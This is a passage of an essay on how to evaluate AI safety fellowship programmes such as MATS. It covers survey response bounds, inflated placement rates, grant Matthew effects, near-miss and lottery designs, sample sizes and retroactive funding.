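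Founder figures are easy to misread, though. MATS reported in its call for applications to its ninth cohort that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. That is a share of people, so three fellows who start one company together add three founders but only one organisation. A founder of a two-person start-up with no users also counts the same as a founder of Apollo.

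A further grant means that a funder reviewed a researcher's plans and thought them worth funding. It can also mean that the researcher couldn't find a job. One former MATS fellow applied for AI safety positions for years and tried living on short-term grants, but found this too stressful.

### The 2024 MATS alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed fellows from its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently). During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post (45%).

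The headline figure depends heavily on whether independent researchers are counted. Some of them may have had a generous grant and others no income. A funder who wants to know how many alumni found an employer in the field should use the 49% figure.

The job-search results have a similar problem. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those of them who gave details had accepted an offer. If the people who gave details were typical, only about 35% of all respondents had accepted a job this way, so a programme could truthfully advertise either 64% or 35%.

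Non-response matters even more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 were working on alignment. The true share must lie between two extremes, one where none of the other 85 were working on alignment and one where all of them were:

$$\frac{56}{157}\approx 36\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{56+85}{157}\approx 90\%$$

For jobs and internships alone, the range is 22% to 76%. Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, the overall share would be 57%. It would be below half only if 22 or fewer of the 85 people who didn't answer were working on alignment. That is possible, since people who have left a field have little reason to fill in a survey about it.

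MATS could narrow the range without another survey by looking up 85 people online, which would take about 14 hours at ten minutes each. In the discussion under the results, MATS wrote that it was already finding out where each alumnus worked, and that the information was usually public.

The survey's cut-off dates also affected a sensitive figure, the share of respondents working on capabilities, meaning work to make AI more powerful. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Two of the five people it had first counted had finished the programme too late to be in the survey's scope, and another two had answered after the data for the report closed. Including those two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS objected that this would mislead, because other alumni had also answered late and only those working on capabilities would be added. The objection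 is fair, but including every late answer would be better than leaving them all out.

### The 2025 survey and its odd employer figures

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses and published results by cohort for 106 of them. Combining the cohorts gives these totals:

| Outcome | Respondents | Share of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Any publication since MATS | 68 | 64% |
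| Paper at a top conference | 35 | 33% |
| Further funding | 49 | 46% |
| Works at an AI safety organisation | 101 | 95% |
| Works at a frontier lab | 86 | 81% |

The last two rows look wrong, and a funder shouldn't rely on either. If both were right, at least 81 of the 106 people would have to be in both. The commentary on the same page puts the share at AI safety non-profits and companies at "50–80%+", and most of that range is well below 95%. The figure for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, is even harder to believe, because when MATS followed up its spring 2024 extension, it found nobody who had planned to join a frontier lab and clearly succeeded. A coding error seems the most likely explanation. For example, the analysis may have treated any answer to a question about employers as a yes.

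Timing is another problem. MATS ran its seventh programme in winter 2024–25, so the eighth was probably in summer 2025. If so, the 33 respondents from cohort 8 answered during the fellowship or just after it, and a funder can learn almost nothing from their current employer about how the fellowship affected their careers.

The response rate was also low, since MATS had more than 450 past and present participants at about that time and only about a quarter answered. With 106 usable answers from 450 people, the share with a publication could be anywhere from 15% to 92%, depending on how many of the others had published. MATS acknowledges that engaged alumni are more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

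When asked how MATS had helped, survey respondents named improved skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three total 75 mentions, and the commentary concludes that connections and credentials dominate. The distinction between skills and credentials matters because a better CV may only move a fellow ahead of an equally good applicant, while better skills make the fellow more useful in any job.

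### Fellows who take another fellowship

The broadest alumni dataset comes from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay found them through LinkedIn, so anyone who didn't list a fellowship there is missing.

Of the 647 people, 72 (11.1%) went on to do another fellowship and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. Thirteen did both, so 139 people (21.5%) did at least one other fellowship. After MATS, 6.9% did another, compared with 20.2% after ERA, a research fellowship with 84 people in the data. These shares are probably too low, because the data include current participants, who have had no chance to start another fellowship.

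Clay finds it inefficient that more than a tenth of people do a second fellowship, since all nine fellowships are meant to lead straight to a job. A commenter replied that some people may need six months to change careers and others three. Both views are plausible, and choosing between them would require knowing what the 72 people did after their second fellowship.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, which surprised several readers who had expected a lower figure. Clay explained that the estimate had no formal definition and came from quick judgements by eye, with AI tools extracting some of the data. Clay put the share working at frontier labs but outside their safety teams at 4.5%, or around 30 people. Both estimates are worth checking properly, because a programme that sends many people to build more powerful AI could do more harm than good.

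### How placement figures can rise without better placements

MATS's published placement rates have stayed close to 80% for over two years, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Where MATS gave the figure | Alumni included | Field of work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alumni survey | 72 respondents from the first four programmes | Alignment | 78% |
| Call for the ninth cohort | Those who graduated before 2025 | AI safety or security | 80% |
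| *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* | All alumni | AI safety or security | About 80% |
| Website, late 2026 | All alumni | AI alignment, transparency and security | 75% |

A wider label is reasonable for a fellowship that no longer covers only alignment, but it can raise the placement rate without anyone changing jobs. If 50 of 100 alumni work on alignment, 15 on computer security and 10 on AI policy, the rate is 50% when the label covers only alignment and 75% when it covers all three fields. Without a breakdown by field, a funder can't tell from the placement rate whether the share working on alignment has gone up or down.

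The most tempting way to raise a placement rate is to admit people who would have been hired anyway. Economists call this cream skimming. Here are two invented programmes:

| | Programme C | Programme D |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 50 | 50 |
| Would have been hired without the programme | 40 | 10 |
| Hired after the programme | 42 | 25 |
| Reported placement rate | 84% | 50% |
| Additional hires | 2 | 15 |

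Programme C achieves much less despite looking much better, even if its selectors only meant to pick the strongest applicants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field, although being willing to work unpaid for a few months doesn't guarantee a job.

Government job-training schemes have had this problem for decades. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) studied a large US scheme that rewarded training centres for their trainees' results. The centres responded to the targets, but the scheme measured results when trainees finished or within a few months, and these early results were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the training's long-run effects. One reason, they say, is that a trainee who goes on to further education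 may earn less at first and more later. The same could happen to a fellow who turns down a job to start a PhD. Cream skimming, or choosing trainees who were already likely to do well, had only small effects on the scheme's efficiency, so a funder of fellowships should worry at least as much about measuring too early.

A programme can also count its own support as a placement. Since most MATS fellows stay for the extension, a survey six months after the main programme would find most of them working on alignment because MATS was still paying them. Further fellowships elsewhere can also be counted as placements. One former MATS fellow, asked in 2024 about their current work, described a project at AI Safety Camp.

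In a follow-up to the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 61% of 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety about five months later. Its breakdown of that figure was 33% doing independent research, 22% in PhD programmes and 6%, or one person, at technical safety organisations. Three respondents had no work. Elsewhere the same report gives the share at established organisations as about 17%, so the categories may overlap. Doctoral research can be very useful, but a donor who reads "61% working full-time" will probably assume that more than one respondent had a job at a technical safety organisation.

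Several programmes can also claim the same person. If a newcomer attends AI Safety Camp and then MATS before joining a non-profit, both programmes can correctly report a placement, and a funder who adds up their reports will count two new researchers. In Clay's data, the alumni counts for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the overall total, probably because some people attended two. The overlap with shorter or earlier-stage programmes is larger. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and the training course ARENA.

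Splitting the credit equally, as fractional counting does for papers, would correct the total but could give too little credit to the programme that made the difference. Funders could instead ask each programme for a confidential list of names and remove the duplicates. They could also ask what everyone admitted was doing 18 months after the main programme ended, with separate counts of jobs, doctorates, grants, further fellowships and people the programme couldn't trace.

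### Grants that lead to more grants

A programme's alumni may win many later grants because they are good researchers, or because an early grant can make the next one easier to win. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, separated the two explanations using a Dutch scheme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. The scheme ranks applicants by their review scores and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off are almost identical to those just below it, so a large difference in their later careers is probably due to the grant. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

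Applicants who narrowly won the first grant had received about €40,000 more in later funding after four years than those who narrowly lost, and about €180,000 more after eight. Over the whole period, they received more than twice as much, excluding the first grant. They were also more likely to win a particular mid-career grant (26% against 10%) and to have become full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

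Part of the gap arose because losers stopped trying. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Dividing the success rates by these figures suggests that about 25% of the losers who applied were successful, and about 44% of the winners who did. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% chance of success, about 15% of them would have won. So the difference in applications explains roughly a third of the 16-point gap on this calculation. (It explains about half if the extra applicants would have had the winners' chance of success.)

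The grant produced no jump in publications, citations or h-index at the cut-off. Bol and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the money helped winners later by improving their record. The earlier award itself may have impressed reviewers, or winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) found a similar pattern in Britain. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, they compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the Medical Research Council with finalists who didn't win. The winners went on to receive more research income but showed no overall difference in publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who didn't. The method is weaker because it adjusts for recorded differences, such as age and earlier funding, but not for anything the funder noticed and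 didn't record.

A review of research funding, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, points out that some of this pattern should be expected, since better researchers deserve more grants. That may explain much of the gap between the best and worst applicants, but not a sudden gap between those with nearly equal scores.

Alignment research has few large funders, which probably makes the problem worse. A Dutch scientist who just misses one grant can apply to the European Research Council, where a different panel judges the proposal. A new alignment researcher has fewer funders to apply to, and the same people may advise several of them. In spring 2024, a place in the MATS extension depended partly on winning outside money, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or from Coefficient Giving, which is also MATS's main funder.

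Suppose a funder narrowly approves one MATS fellow's grant application and narrowly rejects another's. The first fellow gets four more months of research, finishes a paper and wins a second grant from the same funder with both the paper and the earlier grant on her CV. The second takes an ordinary programming job. MATS can then report a fellow with follow-on funding. The funder can also take the second grant as a sign that the first was a good choice, though it is little independent evidence of that because the funder awarded both.

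A grant from a funder with its own reviewers and no connection to the programme is better evidence. Funders could hide applicants' earlier awards from the reviewers scoring a proposal. Telling rejected applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest, costs almost nothing and could keep those who narrowly missed out from giving up.

### Quality-adjusted researcher-years

A placement count gives someone who leaves after a year the same weight as someone who stays for ten. So does the cost per new researcher that AI Safety Camp's outside evaluators calculated. Quality-adjusted researcher-years are an attempt to deal with this. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity, on a topic of standard relevance to safety. The value of a career is then

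$$Q=s\,a\sum_t r_t\,p_t\,q_t\,(1-\delta)^t$$

Here *s* is a weight for the person's role and *a* is their ability. For each year *t* from now, *r* is the relevance of their topic, *p* is their productivity compared with its peak, and *q* is the chance that they are still in the field. The discount rate δ is how much less a year of research is worth if it happens a year later.

Suppose a trainee will do ten years of research and every weight is 1. The table shows how the total depends on the starting date and the discount rate.

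| Discount rate | Starts now | Starts in six months | Starts in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

At a discount rate of 20%, a trainee who starts in four years would have to be 2.2 times as useful per year as one who starts in six months to be worth as much. At 10% the figure is 1.4, and at 30% it is 3.5. The earlier calculation, which used possible dates for the automation of research, gave about 1.3. The discount rate may therefore be the most important choice in the estimate, even if a funder picks it without much thought.

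A high rate makes sense if people who join a small field early can influence everyone who comes later, and if advanced AI may arrive soon. But some of the best safety research may need models and ideas that don't exist yet, which is a reason to choose a low rate. Data on alumni can't determine which rate is right.

Most of the other inputs are guesses too. A programme can record when its fellows start research and, eventually, how long they stay, but it can't observe how relevant a topic is. If one evaluator thinks a fellow's topic is ten times as relevant as the standard one and another thinks it is a tenth as relevant, their totals differ by a factor of 100. Role weights are also arbitrary. For example, counting a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist makes a programme for doctoral students look ten times worse during the years they spend on the degree.

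The method is still useful for comparing programmes that train similar people. If two programmes' fellows start at the same time and stay equally long, the discount rate affects both totals equally, so it can't change which total is higher. An evaluator can also try several values for each guess and check whether the ranking changes.

The calculation also makes it harder for a programme to claim credit for a fellow's whole career. Suppose a fellowship costs $40,800 per additional fellow, Kidd's figure for MATS, and its only effect is that a fellow starts research now instead of a year from now. At a 20% discount rate, the fellow's career is worth 4.46 units with the fellowship and 3.57 without it, so the fellowship adds 0.89 units at about $46,000 each. Crediting the fellowship with the whole career would make the cost appear to be about $9,000 per unit. A funder who uses this method should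 choose the weights before seeing any programme's figures, because a programme that sets its own relevance weight can reach almost any total.

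## Testing whether the support made a difference

The estimate of 0.89 units assumed that the fellow would have started research a year later without the fellowship, which nobody can observe. A funder can't test that assumption with papers, mentor ratings, jobs and grants alone. It also has to compare the people who got support with similar people who didn't.

Suppose Elif took the last place in her fellowship, and Farid, another invented applicant with almost the same score, just missed out. Two years later, both are doing useful alignment research. The programme can count Elif as a success, but Farid's career suggests that she might have done as well without the fellowship. One pair of applicants proves very little, but a few hundred pairs could give the funder a reasonable estimate of the fellowship's effect.

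### What 17 programmes publish

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp. The specialist used AI to find what each programme had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that had it |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
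| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats about the method beside the headline figure | 2 of 17 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |

One person carried out the audit with AI tools and could have missed a document. But programme staff could easily have pointed out a published comparison group, and none of those who replied to the audit did.

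Some programmes don't discuss whether a paper would have been published without their support, and those that do ask participants to guess. In one MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure counts both answers equally, although "possibly" expresses less confidence.

Funders may know more than they publish. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses and wasn't in the audit, said the audit had nudged it to publish its own assessment. That assessment includes a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group. ML4Good hopes to add one for its next cohort.

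Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers faster, and doesn't aim to be the only reason they get there. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. MATS could test whether it speeds people up by finding the date of each person's first paper or research job and comparing Kaplan–Meier curves for fellows and near misses.

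### An evaluation a programme could run

It is easiest to compare accepted and rejected applicants from past cohorts, because the programme already has their application scores and can look up what they did next. Before looking, the programme should publish the outcomes it will measure, the dates it will use and its planned analysis. If it tested six unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it would have a 26% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the fellowship had no effect. Without a public plan, it could also keep the comparison private if the result was embarrassing. The main outcome could be whether a person had done useful alignment research within two years of the admission decision, rather than of the end of the fellowship, since rejected applicants have no end date.

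The next step is to list the people just above and just below the cut-off. Each MATS research stream ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cut-off, but MATS could compare the last person each stream admitted with the next person on that stream's list. Some runners-up will have joined another stream, and MATS would have to leave out those pairs.

The programme must search equally hard for work by both groups. It knows its alumni and has their goodwill, so it will tend to find more of their work. One remedy is to give a researcher the names and old CVs without saying who got in. Paying 350 people $50 each to answer a short questionnaire would cost $17,500 and would narrow the bounds on the result by reducing non-response. The programme also needs a legal basis for using old application data, such as fresh consent. For future cohorts, it can ask for permission on the application form.

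Each person then submits up to three pieces of work, which can include forum posts and negative results. People like Ben can nominate a confidential report for a reviewer to read at the company. Near-miss applicants who joined companies must have the same option, or only the fellows would get credit for confidential work.

Reviewers who don't know who was a fellow then judge the work. An assistant removes names, employers and acknowledgements, and the reviewers answer a plain question, such as whether they would advise another team to use the result. In a small field they will sometimes recognise a project anyway. The programme can check for this by asking them to guess who was a fellow. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

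If one reviewer spent two hours on each of 346 people, and a second reviewer did the same for a fifth of them to check for consistency, the work would take about 830 hours. At $100 an hour it would cost $83,000, about as much as funding two more MATS fellows.

For a new cohort, the programme could do a quick check after six months to test whether its searches work, then carry out the full review after two years. The six-month results shouldn't guide funding, because many fellows would still be on a paid extension.

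### Near misses or a lottery

Comparing applicants who narrowly missed selection with those who narrowly got in doesn't change who gets in, but it depends on the two groups being alike. Selectors' scores are probably imprecise enough for that. One senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If two people start half a point apart and their ratings change independently with that standard deviation, their order has about a 40% chance of reversing. The comparison becomes less reliable if selectors raise the scores of borderline applicants they like.

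Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good raised a different objection. They said the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison around the cut-off never includes those three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the ones most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 20 more people, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist.

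A lottery gives a cleaner comparison. A programme with 120 places could admit its 90 clear favourites, then draw the other 30 at random from the next 60 applicants. Any difference between the winners and losers of the draw would then be due to the fellowship or to chance. Some research funders have begun to use draws like this for applications near the cutoff, according to the Research on Research Institute's summary *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*.

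Kidd opposed randomising admissions at MATS. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, the best of them want only the best applicants, and even a slightly worse match could waste their time. This is a good argument against randomising a whole cohort, but a weaker one against asking a mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take and choosing between them by coin toss.

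Applicants may think it unfair to lose a career opportunity by chance. If the programme explains the draw before people apply, it can answer that luck already decides many places near the cutoff. Bol and colleagues suggest also telling those who lose the draw how close they came. If the programme does this, the study will compare the fellowship with a kinder rejection than most people get, but that seems worth accepting.

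Both designs can overstate what the field gains. If Elif and Farid apply for the same job and Elif gets it because of her fellowship, the comparison will show one success and one failure, although the employer would have hired somebody good either way. To allow for this, an evaluator could ask hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

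### How many people the test needs

Suppose 40% of near misses do useful research within two years, and the fellowship would raise that to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 173$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.40, *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.55 and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise of 25 percentage points would take 62 people per group, while detecting a rise of five would take about 1,530.

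A typical MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, so even a study of all of them would be too small. A study of people near the cut-off would have far fewer participants. With 30 on each side, the chance of detecting a 15-point rise is about 21%, so a programme could learn almost nothing from a null result. It would need six such cohorts to reach the required 173 on each side.

The required sample is probably larger. About a fifth of the fellowship alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. If a fifth of the near misses got equally good training elsewhere, their success rate would be 43% and each group would need about 270 people. If near misses and fellows might not be alike, an analyst can fit a trend line to the scores on each side of the cut-off and compare the two lines there. With evenly spread scores, that takes about four times as many people as comparing two averages, or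 nearly 700 per side.

Pooling cohorts or programmes is the obvious solution to small samples, particularly for LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 participants at a time, or ARENA, which takes 30. The programmes would have to agree on which outcomes to measure. An analyst would compare fellows with near misses inside each programme before averaging the results, because someone who narrowly missed a place at one programme might be among the strongest applicants to another. A shared list of applicants would also show when someone rejected by one programme had joined another. But a pooled result of 15 points could come from one programme that adds 30 and another that adds nothing, so a donor couldn't use it to decide which to support.

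### What happened to scientists who narrowly failed

A much larger near-miss study used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Researchers compared 623 junior scientists who just missed a major grant between 1990 and 2005 with 561 who just won one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the decisions, the two groups were indistinguishable on everything the researchers measured.

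A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, near-miss scientists and winners published about the same number of papers, but the near-miss scientists' papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss scientists' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

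Dropouts make it hard to establish that failure makes people stronger. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers each include 40 excellent researchers. If 12 of the weaker losers give up, 40 of the remaining 88 are excellent. That is 45%, compared with 40% of the winners, even though nobody has improved.

The NIH researchers tried to correct for this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near misses were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably helped those who persevered.

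*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, which uses 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, casts doubt on that conclusion. Among applicants near the funding cutoff who later reapplied, those first rejected were better cited between the two applications than those first funded. The difference disappeared when all applicants near the cutoff were included, whether or not they reapplied. A likely explanation is that rejected applicants mostly reapply if their research is going well, while winners reapply regardless. Removing the weakest winners can't fully correct for that, because there may not be enough equally well-cited winners to compare with the rejected applicants who reapplied. One of the study's public reviewers noted that the benefit of rejection seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

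The same data show how much a simple comparison can exaggerate the value of a grant. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

A fellowship's main effect might be to stop people from giving up on alignment research. If an evaluation followed only the narrowly rejected applicants who were still doing it, they might look as good as the fellows, and a funder could wrongly decide that the fellowship was useless.

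### Paying for research after it succeeds

A funder can avoid some guesswork by paying for research once its value is clearer. *Retroactive Funding* (2026), a guide from the open-source software funder Gitcoin, dates this idea to 2021 and credits it to Vitalik Buterin and the team behind the cryptocurrency network Optimism. They reasoned that results are easier to judge than proposals.

People close to alignment research had already tried something similar. In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace offered to buy the credit for good works that were already finished. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists eight submissions, ranging from research to party planning, and acknowledges that some evaluations were very rough. After paying out $5,000 of a planned $10,000, the scheme cut the application for its final round to a one-sentence description, an optional link and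 a price (The Impact Purchase, 2015).

The AI Alignment Prize, which ran for about a year from November 2017, is a better guide to what this would mean for new researchers. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported more than 40 entries in the first round and gave six winners a total of $15,000, or less than $375 per entry. By the fourth round, the prizes had risen to $20,000, but only ten people or teams entered. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation had been falling from round to round. In the discussion under *Announcement*, one commenter suggested that newcomers had tried early on and given up because the winning entries were so polished. Another thought AI safety camps were a significantly more effective use of money.

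Paying for work after it is finished may also change very little. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a write-up of a tournament on existential risk. The tournament had ended months earlier, so the award can't have been the reason anyone ran it. In Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, only three of the 20 valid submissions were new articles, though the organisers were fairly sure they had helped to bring about those three. A prize for old work can still encourage new work if researchers trust the funder to keep paying.

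Few newcomers can work for a year in the hope of a prize. Impact certificates are meant to help by letting an investor pay for a project at the start in return for a share of any later award. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, tried certificates with projects in many fields, including AI alignment. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of them, and five funders agreed to judge the results in 2025 and reward the successes. Manifund (2024) reported that investors had shown less interest than it hoped, and that it hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. A smaller scheme paid $16,000 to 12 projects for a prediction-market site, but its judges lost interest from month to month and finished the last evaluation a month late.

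In its later retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund still calls these markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale. But it admits that its plan to prove the idea with small tests didn't work out, partly because few people can judge such investments.

Retroactive funding also rewards luck. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless trainees, and on a hard question the careful ones have a 20% chance of a breakthrough and the careless ones 10%. A third of the winners will be careless, and most of the careful trainees will get nothing. If a project costs $40,000 and has a one in five chance of success, the prize has to be $200,000 to cover the average cost. A funder can spread the money more sensibly by also paying for sound negative results. It should also consider what could have gone wrong. Otherwise, a trainee who publishes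 a dangerous attack method that nobody happens to misuse will look as deserving as one who took precautions.

Entrants can also lobby the judges. In a field where everyone knows who evaluates the work, a trainee can send drafts to likely judges, cite them generously and adopt their favourite theories. Gitcoin's *Retroactive Funding Ecosystem* warns that repeat entrants learn to write for the criteria, and that judges tend to over-reward whatever is easy to measure. A funder could make lobbying harder by drawing the judges from a large pool after the deadline and hiding the entrants' names.

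### Deciding before the results arrive

A lottery that started in January 2027 and needed six cohorts, at two a year, would finish its two-year follow-up in mid-2031. That could easily be too late for a funder who sees a 30% chance of AI fully automating its own research by the end of 2028. Kidd made a similar argument, pointing out that MATS's most valuable results usually appear 6 to 18 months after a cohort ends and that there may be only a few years left.

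This is a good reason not to delay funding until a trial is over, but it doesn't apply to old applications. People who applied in 2023 and 2024 have already had two years, so a near-miss study of them could be finished within months and wouldn't take a place away from anyone. Suppose a funder spends $20 million a year on fellowships, and the study has a one in ten chance of leading it to spend that money in a way that achieves 30% more. The expected gain is worth $600,000 a year, several times the cost of the reviewers and questionnaires.

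Some funding decisions can't wait even a few months. For example, a trainee whose stipend ends in March needs an answer in February. Lightcone Commons, the platform that took over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, has a partial solution. It plans a funding round every three months, but funders can also give chosen people a budget for making grants immediately. If the next round backs a project that already received $10,000 this way, the first $10,000 refills the grantmaker's budget. The platform also encourages funders to give more to grantmakers whose past choices turned out well, so grantmakers take on the risk of paying trainees early.

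A funder could similarly give trainees small, quick grants at the start and reserve further money for people whose work other teams are using a year later. Farid should also be able to apply for the second payment, even though no programme admitted him.
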